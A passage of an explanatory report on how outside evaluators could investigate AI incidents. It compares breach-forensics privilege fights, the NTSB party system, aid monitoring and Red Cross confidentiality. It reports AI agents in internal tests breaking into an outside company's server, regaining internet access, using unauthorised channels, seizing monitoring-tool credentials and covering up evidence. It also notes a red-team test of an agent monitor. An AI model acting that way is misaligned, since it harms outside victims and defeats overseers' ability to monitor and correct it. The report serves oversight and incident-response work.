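A breached company that hopes to use these rules first hires an outside law firm. The law firm then signs a contract with a forensic firm, often with the company as a third party. The contract states that the investigators work at the lawyers' direction, and the report goes to the lawyers, who decide who else may read it. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

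If somebody later sues, the company has to prove that the protection applies. For work-product protection, the judge asks whether the company would have commissioned much the same report without the threat of a lawsuit. Most companies would want to know how an intruder got in anyway, so the test is hard to pass.

### Two reports that lost protection

In July 2019, Capital One discovered the theft of data on about 100 million people. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and within days the bank and the firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The agreement put Debevoise in charge but described the same services as the bank's earlier retainer with Mandiant. Capital One first paid Mandiant from that retainer, which it had booked as a "business critical" expense. When the retainer ran out, the bank used its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled the payments as legal costs.

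The bank's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. A magistrate judge at the federal court in eastern Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order a month later (*In re Capital One*, 2020). Nobody disputed that the bank had expected to be sued, but it could not show that Mandiant would have written a different report under the old contract. The bank had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the findings for more than a lawsuit.

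The law firm Clark Hill tried another defence. Hackers attacked it in September 2017, and confidential information about a client, Guo Wengui, later became public. When Guo sued, Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security firm, eSentire, to get the business running again, and one by Duff & Phelps, which its outside lawyers had hired only to help them give legal advice.

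Boasberg read the Duff & Phelps report in private and concluded that there had been only one real investigation. The record of eSentire's work stopped two days after the attack began, just as Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also stated in writing that its understanding of the attack came "solely" from its outside lawyers and their consultants. The report contained pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg rejected both kinds of protection.

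Both companies sensibly gave the findings in their reports to the people who could fix the problem and to public bodies with reason to know about it. This counted against them in court. Capital One had also been prudent enough to have a retainer in place, and that counted against it too.

Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies to drop their retainers or hire unfamiliar firms. The district judge replied that companies could use a different vendor, a different scope of work or a different team. ArentFox Schiff advised clients to consider hiring a new expert after each breach, and to ask for verbal reports and less written detail.

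A company can keep a report secret if it runs two separate investigations. In 2015, a court protected the work of a team that served the retailer Target's lawyers, because another team had separately investigated how the breach happened. But Target had a particular reason to pay for both, since the payment-card industry required an independent investigation. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues asked ran double investigations mainly to protect legal privilege, and most thought them too expensive.

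### What lawyers' control does to the record

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written final report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of their cases produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. A forensic investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

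Where a report did exist, lawyers had often shaped it. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. The same lawyer said a forensic firm with nine ideas for repairs should leave them out of the report, in case the client adopted only three and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

This leaves the company's engineers with little to work from. They may hear the findings only once, from a lawyer who has not fully understood them. One investigator recalled dealing with a company lawyer who specialised in real estate. If the engineers who heard the briefing leave, the company loses that knowledge, and those who remain have no document to show a manager who doubts that the repairs are worth the money. Insurers almost never receive written findings, so they learn little about which precautions work. Lawyers are also more willing to commission a report when the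 company behaved well, so the worst failures are the least documented.

Lawyers' control can also slow the response. Some lawyers insisted on being copied into every email. One investigator complained that evidence can disappear while a request for information passes through the lawyers. The same could happen in an AI incident, because an agent's computing environment may reset without warning.

The lawyers had some good reasons for avoiding written reports. Early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed an IT director's hacked computer until timestamps showed that the intrusion had started before that computer was compromised. Forensic firms also pad their reports with stock recommendations that advertise their other services. But a careful editor could deal with both problems without abolishing the report. Schwarcz and colleagues also point out that most breaches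 never lead to a lawsuit, so many companies give up a useful document to protect themselves in lawsuits that are never filed.

The study's interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. The researchers found many of their subjects through lists of law firms that insurers approve, and they took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. Forensic firms also have a commercial interest in writing reports, so their answers are easier to discount than those of the lawyers, who were describing their own instructions.

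Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would apply when a breach occurs, whether or not a lawyer is involved. A company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing protection in court. In return, it would have to disclose specified forensic evidence, so that it could still be held to account. AI developers can't create this privilege by contract, because only legislators and courts decide what is privileged.

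OpenAI's response in July 2026 fits the usual pattern, since CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. Legal privilege may be why nobody outside has seen CrowdStrike's findings. That privilege might not hold, because courts have also considered whether a company publicly advertised its forensic firm's work, and OpenAI has told the public that CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of the attack. METR and Redwood Research were always going to publish, so privilege was unlikely to hide their conclusions.

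A developer can let its lawyers have their own expert and ask a second firm for a plain written account of what happened and what needs repair, accepting that a court may one day read it. This costs more, but engineers who are about to restart a dangerous system need more than a summary of a phone call.

### Letting the manufacturer help without letting it write the conclusions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and some accidents on roads, railways and water. It can inspect wreckage, demand records and summon witnesses. But it has only a few hundred employees and cannot know every aircraft as well as the company that built it, so it uses what it calls the party system.

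The NTSB's lead investigator invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident and who can send qualified technical people. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union might take part. They cannot send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Their technical people join groups that examine subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders and write up the facts. An NTSB investigator leads each group.

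After that, NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. A party that disagrees can submit its own proposed findings, which the public can read.

The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly discussed the possible cause. In 2024 it ended Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had briefed reporters about an Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in mid-air.

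US law keeps the board's report, including its view of the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use much of the factual material. The companies can therefore help establish the facts without contributing to a conclusion about the cause that opponents could use against them in court. Schwarcz and colleagues want a similar arrangement for cybersecurity.

The party system, in which companies involved in an accident help the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate it, has a built-in conflict of interest. RAND, a research organisation, examined the system at the NTSB's request in *Safety in the Skies* (1999). Victims' families often sue these companies, which therefore have a reason to steer the inquiry away from themselves. The companies also learn things early that may help them in court, while the families have no place in the process. RAND found the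 NTSB's staff badly overstretched, which made it harder for them to test what the parties told them. It did not recommend abolishing the system, but it wanted the NTSB to draw more on independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

Investigators can't use legal powers to obtain a record that does not exist. Boeing told the NTSB that it could find no documents recording the work on the missing door plug, and its cameras had already recorded over the factory footage. Voluntary investigators of an AI incident would face this problem sooner, because they could not even demand a search for records.

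The party system suggests letting a company help establish the facts but not write the explanation, which is better than either trusting the company or shutting it out. In the Anthropic incidents, for example, engineers from Anthropic and Irregular could have worked in the same group to establish who had configured the network and when. Independent investigators would then have written the explanation alone.

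### A review board without the power to compel

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work the following year inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. The order required it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

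Its best-known review, published in April 2024, shows how much a board can achieve through cooperation alone. The review covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They reached the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

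Microsoft cooperated with the board, which nevertheless concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was "inadequate". In a September 2023 post, Microsoft had said that the hackers probably got the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, but it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

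A company might resist such questions more easily from three visiting researchers than from a government board. Microsoft also sells a lot of software to the government, so it had good reason to cooperate. A smaller company with no federal contracts might have declined.

The board had no chance to test this further. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The Hugging Face attack, eighteen months later, would have been a natural case for it. The NTSB is more secure because Congress established it by law, though it is not entirely safe from politics either.

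### What carries over to AI

The NTSB investigated an AI failure after a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was a party to the investigation. The car's records showed that its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, so it failed to predict her path. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software and reported that the car would have braked in time to avoid her or hit her at a lower speed.

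That replay was useful, but investigators depended on Uber to run it. Investigators of an AI incident depend even more on the developer, because they may need hundreds of replays to find out why a model acted as it did, and only the developer holds the model. Unlike aircraft crash investigators, however, they can repeat the incident with a single detail changed.

The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Aviation investigators can draw on universities, government laboratories and retired engineers, but RAND still found the NTSB struggling to keep up. Far fewer people outside the leading AI developers know how to investigate a thousand cooperating agents, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or rely on one for access. A developer's rivals have the skill, but they also want its secrets. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would at first have to rely on the companies it investigates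 even more than the NTSB does.

It would also need legal powers. As of late November 2026, no standing body appeared to have both the NTSB's independence and its power to compel evidence for AI incidents in general. The experts quoted by Common Dreams were calling for such a body because the United States had none. California can seek documents through its lawsuit against OpenAI, but the arguments over privilege arise again in a lawsuit.

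The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers could get investigators much of what Wijk and colleagues had to request as a favour. But the Commission would be checking whether the company had broken the law or created a systemic risk, and a company facing a large fine will want its lawyers to handle the answers. The EU's AI Act does not require the Commission to publish an account of what caused an incident, so other developers might learn nothing from it.

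## What humanitarian partnerships show

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008. Aid agencies had people and supplies ready, but they needed permission from a military government that was failing its own citizens. The government kept most foreign aid workers out for about three weeks, and agreed to admit them after the UN secretary-general met its leader on 23 May.

Aid agencies have long worked in a hurry on terms that somebody else sets. Outside evaluators are in a similar position when they ask a developer to let them study an AI incident, but they have much less experience of it. Aid agencies also have to protect people who may suffer if information leaks. For example, a prisoner who complains to a visiting aid worker about a guard is still in that guard's power after the visitor leaves.

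Needing permission can distort an agency's judgement. *Coordinating in Crisis* (2025), a paper from the international aid network ICVA, says agencies in politically sensitive countries have protected their relations with governments "at times to the detriment" of people in need. It gives Myanmar, Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia as examples. METR's investigators admitted to a milder form of the same pressure when they wrote about OpenAI.

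### Borrowing experts at short notice

In a standby partnership, an outside organisation agrees before a crisis to keep staff or equipment ready to lend. This resembles a commercial retainer, except that the partner often bears the cost. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has such agreements with governments, charities and companies. At the World Health Organization, the partner pays the expert's salary, travel and insurance. WHO reports that it has obtained specialists in climate change and data management whom it could not have found among its own staff. WHO's *Standby Partners* covers emergencies including the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar and an outbreak of Marburg virus in Rwanda.

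An expert lent to a humanitarian agency works for that agency. Before UNHCR asks a partner for an expert, its representative in the country must endorse written terms for the job. This establishes early what the expert will do, but it also means the expert is not an independent observer. An AI developer that borrowed engineers from a security firm under the same arrangement would gain staff but not an independent assessment.

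An agreement doesn't guarantee that a partner will send anyone. UNHCR warns its staff that partners may lack money or suitable candidates. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Humanitarian surge*, a 2024 study of emergency staffing, found that shortages are common and that organisations often take people from one crisis to deal with another. Too many experts stay only briefly, and they often don't know the place they have come to help. AI developers could face the same shortage, since OpenAI and Anthropic turned to METR within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026.

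The UN keeps a separate pool of people for the first days of a disaster. A UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team finds out what is needed and helps organise arriving aid groups. According to DSB, Norway's civil protection agency, a team can deploy anywhere in the world within 12 to 48 hours (*UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC)*). OCHA, the UN office that runs the system, gives 24 to 48 hours in *United Nations Disaster and Coordination Assessment (UNDAC)*. Both figures describe what teams can do, which is weaker evidence than a record of actual arrival times.

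The affected government or the UN's senior humanitarian official in the country can ask for a team, which is free. The team works under that official and supports the national authorities, who remain in charge of the response. OCHA's *UNDAC Handbook* (2024) describes a systematic evaluation after each mission that informs later editions of the handbook.

A review summarised in Groupe URD's *UNDAC Evaluation Report, 2011* (2011) found the teams' role "both valid and effective". This is encouraging, but it judges the role as a whole, not the accuracy of the teams' first assessments. A fast team also cannot make the organisations around it respond quickly. According to ICVA, a 2023 independent review of how the main international agencies respond to people displaced within their own countries called the system "too slow to respond".

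### Paying monitors to go where staff cannot

In third-party monitoring, an agency pays another organisation to check that aid has arrived in places too dangerous for the agency's own staff. *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) covers the practice in Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria. It draws on 59 interviews for the Afghan and Syrian cases and mainly on documents for Somalia.

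The researchers estimated that agencies were already spending about $200 million a year on this monitoring in Afghanistan, where one visit by a field monitor cost $2,000 to $4,000. The UN's World Food Programme used 108 monitors to follow its work in 33 Afghan provinces. Monitors mostly did simple checks, such as recording how much food an agency's partner had distributed and to whom.

Agencies took a long time to set up third-party monitoring. Signing a contract typically took two to four months, and the monitoring organisation often could not start recruiting until the contract was signed. One agency needed about a year to build a system that made good use of the data. But once monitors were working, they could often visit more frequently than agency staff because their security rules were looser. The World Bank's *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments* reports that monitors in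 Afghanistan made thousands of visits and provided information in time to correct projects under way.

Accuracy was mixed. Most agencies in Afghanistan rated the credibility of the data between 5 and 7 out of 10, and those working in Syria gave an average of 7. Almost all the agencies had frequently found irregularities, including data from places the monitors had not visited. These ratings are customers' opinions from 2016 and are at best a rough guide. One donor's representative said that monitoring had reduced fraud in Somalia, but Sagmeister and colleagues give no figures to support this.

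Agencies responded by checking the monitors. Some required photographs stamped with the time and location, and the World Food Programme made random visits to confirm that monitors had gone where they said. One agency compared reports from government staff, aid workers and monitors to establish who had been where. An AI developer or evaluator could similarly ask for the transcript behind each important claim and have a second person read a random selection.

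### Monitors who depend on their customers

An aid agency usually hires monitors to check another organisation that it funds. A monitor can therefore find fault without criticising its customer, which is a better arrangement than a developer paying for an investigation of itself. But the agency also has to satisfy its donors, and it may not welcome news that its programme is failing. According to *Accountability and Learning in Insecure Environments* (2016), a report from the Berlin think tank GPPi, monitoring systems in dangerous places were best suited to satisfying donors and showing what agencies had delivered.

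Competition for contracts gave monitors reasons to overstate what they could do. In Afghanistan, people set up new organisations just to bid for monitoring work, and some could not survive after a contract ended. One person told the researchers that monitors accept every job and "never say, 'No, it is too dangerous'". Several agencies found that a monitor had less access to an area than it had claimed.

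Some organisations delivered aid in one project and monitored a competitor in another. Interviewees feared that this dual role made monitors too harsh on rivals or too gentle with peers, though Sagmeister and colleagues could not confirm either effect. Irregular had a related conflict of interest when it investigated its own test environment.

Familiarity can also bias monitors. A charity in Syria found that its staff had become too close to the bakery owners who received its flour. It considered bringing in outsiders, but Sagmeister and colleagues expected outsiders to develop the same bias if they kept visiting the same bakeries. Monitors with strong local ties can often reach places that strangers cannot, but there were signs that they were less willing to report corruption because they risked losing their access or being put in danger.

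Agencies also passed danger on to the monitors. All but one of the monitoring organisations interviewed had had field workers kidnapped, killed or threatened with either. Most had no robust security procedures, and only one of the agencies that hired them had accepted responsibility for their safety. *Eyes and Ears on the Ground* (Steets, Sagmeister and Rupport, 2016) also describes moving risk to local staff and outside organisations as one of the drawbacks of monitoring in these places.

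Sagmeister and colleagues recommend that agencies pay for monitors' insurance and share security advice with them. AI evaluators risk being hacked rather than kidnapped, and a developer increases that risk when it gives them stolen passwords and working attacks. It is fair for the developer to pay for the extra protection, as long as the payment does not depend on what the evaluators conclude.

Monitors sometimes collected information that nobody used. In Somalia, agencies asked for more data before working out how it would improve their programmes. Agencies that relied on monitors for years could lose the ability to do the monitoring themselves, and some found it easier to keep an existing contract even after an area had become safe enough for their own staff. Sagmeister and colleagues therefore advise using outside monitors only as a last resort or to supplement an agency's own checks.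 An AI developer that sent every worrying transcript to outsiders could similarly lose the ability to assess transcripts itself, leaving nobody ready to read the next one overnight.

### Evaluating a response while it is happening

A real-time evaluation takes place while aid workers are still responding to a disaster. The evaluators spend a short time in the field and tell managers what they found before they leave, so managers can act without waiting for a written report.

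The written report may take much longer. The main evaluation of the international response to Haiti's earthquake of 12 January 2010 described the situation after three months, but its final version is dated 31 August. Managers in Haiti may have heard the main findings sooner, but anyone who relied on the final text got it more than seven months after the earthquake, when many early decisions could no longer be changed.

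The big agencies later made more use of peer reviews, in which experienced staff from several aid organisations briefly visit a response and advise its leaders. After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in November 2013, peer reviewers finished within about three months, while a fuller independent evaluation came out in October 2014. Peer reviewers are faster partly because they already know how the system works, but they are less independent because their employers belong to it.

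Little strong evidence shows that either kind of review improves the outcome of a response. Nobody can repeat a disaster without the evaluators to see what would have changed, and managers who adopt a recommendation may have been planning the change already. Reviews also take time from people who are helping victims.

Reporting early is still worth copying. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a first draft within days, well before they published. Evaluators in a live AI incident could also brief the responders each evening and say how sure they are of each finding. Both sides should keep notes of these briefings, or nobody will later know what the company knew when it made a decision.

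### The Red Cross's conditions for speaking publicly

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and tries to protect civilians in wars. It normally reports abuses only to the authorities responsible for them. The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event* (2005) sets out the guidelines, first adopted in 1981, that it follows when this fails.

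| Step | Who hears about it | What the ICRC discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential dialogue | The authorities responsible | Its findings and recommendations |
| Approach to third parties | Governments or others who have influence and will keep the matter confidential | Only as much confidential information as they strictly need |
| Public declaration about the dialogue | Everyone | That the talks or the response to its advice are unsatisfactory, without details of the findings |
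| Public condemnation | Everyone | That a party to the conflict has violated the law |

The ICRC condemns a party publicly only if four conditions hold:

1. The violations are major, and are repeated or likely to recur.
2. Its staff have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established their existence and extent.
3. Private talks have failed to end them, as have any approaches to third parties.
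4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The ICRC argues that this secrecy gives it access, because warring parties would very likely stop its work if they thought its findings could end up in a court case or a public inquiry. It therefore refuses to give evidence about specific violations, and the rules of the International Criminal Court protect its confidential information. METR has no such protection, so a court could probably order it to hand over what a company had told it in confidence.

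Secrecy has also done terrible harm. In October 1942 the ICRC's leaders decided not to appeal publicly about the treatment of civilians in the war, partly because they feared losing access to prisoners of war. The organisation has since called its silence about the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history. In 2003 its staff saw American forces mistreating prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and complained privately. Most of the public learned of the abuse from photographs that appeared in April 2004. The ICRC said its complaints had brought some improvements, but outsiders could not verify this while the complaints were secret.

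Speaking out doesn't always work either. In June 2007 the ICRC publicly condemned Myanmar's government for abuses that included forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. The ICRC had been unable to visit the country's prisons on its usual terms since late 2005, so it had little access left to lose. It did not resume those visits until 2013.

These cases don't show how often confidentiality prevents abuse, because the successes are mostly secret too. The written conditions are still useful because they let the ICRC warn authorities that its silence depends on their willingness to act on its advice, and they give its staff something to cite when a government asks for unlimited secrecy.

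The ICRC's public declaration about the dialogue would be the easiest practice for AI evaluators to borrow. An evaluator could announce that a company had not responded adequately to its recommendations, without revealing them. The ICRC makes such declarations partly so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions in public is a partial step towards this practice.

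The ICRC's conditions would need a deadline before anyone used them in an AI incident. Its guidelines don't specify how long private talks may continue before they count as a failure. A diplomat may reasonably spend months trying to improve a prison, but an AI agent with stolen passwords can do a lot of damage in one night.

### When the Red Cross lost people's secrets

In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers used to help separated families find one another. The servers held personal data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners, migrants and missing people. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data, according to ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

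The hackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw in software that checks users' identities. The ICRC had not installed the patch in time. According to the ICRC's February 2022 account, a security company it had already hired to help protect its systems noticed something odd on the servers, and by 18 January, 70 days after the break-in, investigators had established that hackers had been inside. The intrusion came to light only because the ICRC had begun installing better detection tools under a plan launched the previous year.

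The ICRC took the servers offline and announced the attack on 19 January. The Australian Red Cross, which used the database for its own cases, says it learned of the incident on 20 January. Time zones may explain the gap, but a partner with frightened clients should be told before the press. The ICRC later corrected what its first announcement had said about an outside contractor. Early warnings will sometimes contain such mistakes, but the ICRC was still right to send one.

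Warning the half a million victims was difficult because some were migrants with no fixed address and others lived in remote villages. Red Cross workers used telephone calls, letters, hotlines and public announcements, and sometimes travelled to tell people in person. They gave priority to those most at risk.

The ICRC published the date of the break-in and its own failure to install the patch. Mardini, the organisation's director-general, concedes in *ICRC cyber-attack* that sharing such information "is not a comfortable exercise". The ICRC withheld details of who the victims were and where they came from, because this information could have endangered them. It also withheld the design of its systems to avoid helping other attackers. This is a good example for an AI company deciding what to publish, because the ICRC disclosed an embarrassing failure while protecting the victims.

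It had no evidence of who the hackers were, but it offered to speak with them confidentially, as it would with an armed group, to persuade them not to release the data.

The ICRC decided not to restore the services until outside testers had tried to break into every application and system, with satisfactory results. In June, the ICRC reported that it had relaunched the systems after such tests (ICRC, 2022). When it later advised people affected by the breach, some tools were still not working at full capacity. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its hacking tests two days after it found the intrusion on its package server.

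Because of the ICRC's caution, families looking for missing relatives had only a minimal service for months, while staff tracked cases on simple spreadsheets. But the spreadsheets let the ICRC keep some service running without using a dangerous system. A company withdrawing a chatbot that people in crisis rely on could prepare a similar fallback, such as a plain page that connects them with a human helpline.

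Most of what is known about the breach comes from the ICRC. It credited specialist firms with helping, but its February statement did not name them or include their reports, so the public had to rely on the ICRC's own account.

### Humanitarian AI tools

Very little evidence has been published about outsiders testing humanitarian AI tools during an incident or helping agencies withdraw them. The nearest well-documented case is Tessa, a chatbot offered in 2023 by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American health charity. The activist Sharon Maxwell tried it that May and reported that it had encouraged her to count calories and lose weight, which can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder.

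The charity at first disputed Maxwell's account, then withdrew the chatbot, Tessa, within days. It said that the company running Tessa had added generative AI without the charity's knowledge. Maxwell's experience helped her recognise the danger, and she needed only public access to find it. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that a charity's expertise won't protect its users if a supplier can change the product without telling the charity.

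### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike most governments that receive disaster aid, an AI company controls both the evidence and the system that caused the harm. Myanmar's government could keep aid workers out after the 2008 cyclone, but it had not caused the storm, and outsiders could study satellite pictures and talk to people who had left the country. When agents escape from a developer's internal test, the developer has the model and most of the transcripts, so nobody else can reconstruct the whole event from a distance.

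A prison is a closer comparison, because the government runs it and may be abusing the prisoners. But ICRC delegates insist on speaking to prisoners in private and can compare what different prisoners tell them. Some prisoners will eventually be released and can speak for themselves. An evaluator can question an AI model only if the developer provides access, and the model's answers may be poor evidence of why it acted as it did. Anthropic learned this when it relied too heavily on what Claude had written about being in a simulation.

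The ICRC also has a stronger claim to access than external AI evaluators do. In wars between states, the Geneva Conventions require governments to let it visit prisoners of war. A government that dislikes the ICRC cannot easily find a replacement with the same standing, whereas an AI company can invite a different evaluator or none.

Secrecy also serves different people in the two settings. The ICRC's confidentiality protects its access to prisoners, whom careless publicity could expose to revenge. Most of the secrecy in an AI investigation protects a company's trade secrets or reputation. Some of it protects victims' passwords and private conversations, and an evaluator has good reason to accept strict limits on that material. The ICRC's experience gives much less support for letting a company hide its own mistakes.

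The nearest equivalent to a private conversation with a prisoner may be the records of the people or organisations that an AI system has harmed. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to reconstruct the attack on its own servers. A chatbot user who has saved a harmful conversation can show it to an evaluator. Such records cover only part of what happened. But an evaluator who promises a company confidentiality about its internal files can still collect victims' records and publish what they show, as long as the victims agree.

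## Arranging outside help before an incident

OpenAI and its three investigators spent part of the summer of 2026 settling matters they could have settled in the spring. They did not agree on the questions until the day the investigators arrived, and they had to sort out the cyber classifiers, processing limits and missing transcripts during the visits, when OpenAI's staff were already busy.

Security firms sell retainers and aid agencies keep standby rosters to avoid this kind of delay. An AI developer can likewise arrange help in advance, but it also has to prepare its records and models for outsiders to use.

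### Six preparations

Each step below has one owner, because a job assigned to a committee is easy to postpone. Each step also has a pass-or-fail test.

| Step | Owner | Test of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose evaluators and a substitute | Head of safety | Every quarter, each one confirms that it has people free and declares any conflict |
| Sign standard terms | Chief lawyer | Work can start once the parties fill in the dates, systems and questions |
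| Set call-out triggers | Head of incident response | Staff apply the triggers to last year's alerts and count the misses and false alarms |
| Prepare a secure workspace | Head of security | A visitor opens an old transcript and runs an analysis within two hours of arriving |
| Keep protected logs | Head of infrastructure | A red-team partner tries to delete an entry and fails; staff retrieve a whole day's transcripts with exact times |
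| Rehearse | A board member | In an unannounced weekend exercise, an evaluator is reading records within 24 hours |

A developer needs a substitute for its usual evaluator, which may have worked on the system that failed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. If that system missed a later attack and METR investigated, METR would have to judge whether its own test should have found the weakness.

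The substitute also has to be available. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks to rivals less likely, but a developer could find during an incident that its substitute can't help because of a contract with a rival.

Publication rights are a good reason to sign terms early, because a company in the middle of an incident does not have weeks to argue about them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. OpenAI denies that it sought approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic says the description does not fit all its discussions.

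The triggers for calling an evaluator have to be selective. METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, and its Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder. A developer could call an evaluator when an agent enters an outside system without permission, tampers with records or monitoring, or communicates with other agents through an unauthorised channel. For a public product, the trigger could be a credible report of serious injury, or a harmful fault that staff cannot explain within a day. The duty officer should be able to call the evaluator without asking the team whose tests might have to stop.

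At OpenAI, a rule about unauthorised channels would have led to a call for outside help on 27 June, eight days before the company took its package server offline. Because it is easy to write a rule that catches an attack after the fact, staff should also test the rule on alerts that turned out to be harmless.

Embedded evaluators need a workspace with company laptops, a capable model without cyber classifiers, high processing limits with an alarm for unusual spending, and a room where staff can talk privately. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. An observer might stop someone from copying secrets, but a researcher is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague is listening. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV.

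METR also argues that companies should give the software that records agents' behaviour the same protection as their most critical security systems, because agents have begun to cover up evidence. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools, which supports METR's argument.

The recording software should run outside the agent's environment and send each entry immediately to storage that accepts additions but not changes. Each entry can carry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An intruder with full control could recalculate every later hash, so the company should send the latest one to an outside firm every hour. The firm would then notice if earlier entries had been rewritten, without holding any transcripts.

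Hashes protect only what the software recorded, so if an agent falsifies its transcript as it runs, the preserved copy will contain the same false entries. The machines that carry out the commands should therefore keep their own log, so that investigators can compare it with the transcript.

### A constructed timetable

The timetable below is an invented example and does not describe any company's plan. In it, an agent in an internal test has broken into another company's server. The clock starts when a trigger is met, even if staff are still unsure what happened.

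| Time | What outsiders receive | What outsiders deliver |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The victim gets a provisional warning. The forensic responder gets copies of the affected servers and logs. The evaluator gets a phone call, a page of known facts and a list of the records staff are saving. | The victim says what it has seen. The forensic responder confirms that its copies are readable. The evaluator names its team, declares conflicts and lists other records to save. |
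| First three days | The evaluator gets the workspace and every transcript that fits a simple selection rule. The red-team partner gets a sealed-off copy of the repaired system. | The evaluator briefs responders each evening and says how sure it is. The red-team partner lists the ways out that are still open, before anyone restarts the tests. |
| Second week | The evaluator gets missing records, staff interviews and any logs the victim agrees to share. | The evaluator gives the company written interim findings and publishes a note on its scope, access and gaps. |
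| Second month | The evaluator gets training records, supervised experiments on a sealed copy of the model, and the company's written comments. | The evaluator publishes its report, a redaction statement and a list of questions it could not answer. |

Evaluators do little on the first day because staff are busy stopping the system and visitors would get in the way. Their most useful contribution is the list of records to save, since some may be gone by the time the evaluators arrive.

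By the second week, staff will have an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The evaluators should write down their own before reading the staff's, or they may check the company's theory instead of looking for a better one.

The public needs some information well before the final report. A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, suggests telling people whether the company has paused access, why the incident prompted an investigation, who is conducting it and when the next update will come. Evaluators and officials may need much more detail, but the company should give instructions for repeating the attack only to those who need them. This division is sensible as long as the company doesn't use the danger of imitation as an excuse to hide its own mistakes.

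METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts. Wijk and colleagues published 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, so a report in the second month is realistic for a complicated case. However, they did not have to deal with training records or experiments on the main model.

OpenAI found the intruder on its server on 5 July. If it had followed this timetable from then, evaluators would have been at work by 8 July, the day agents got back onto the internet, though the evaluators might still have missed it.

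### What an investigation costs

The OpenAI investigation gives a rough idea of scale. Three people spent six days on site and used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or about $22,000 per person-day on site.

Both totals are minimums because they leave out the work that Wijk and colleagues did elsewhere, including much of the drafting. If all three had worked every weekday from 30 July until they published on 26 August, they would have spent 60 person-days. The credits would then come to less than $7,000 per person-day, not including the investigators' pay. These figures also leave out the time that OpenAI's staff spent on interviews, data requests and drafts.

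METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks at first. Since the total effort depends heavily on the number of people, the table gives two assumed team sizes alongside other recent work. Its figures are based on everyone working full time, five days a week.

| Engagement | People | Length | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, on site only | 3 | 6 days | 18 |
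| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 30 |
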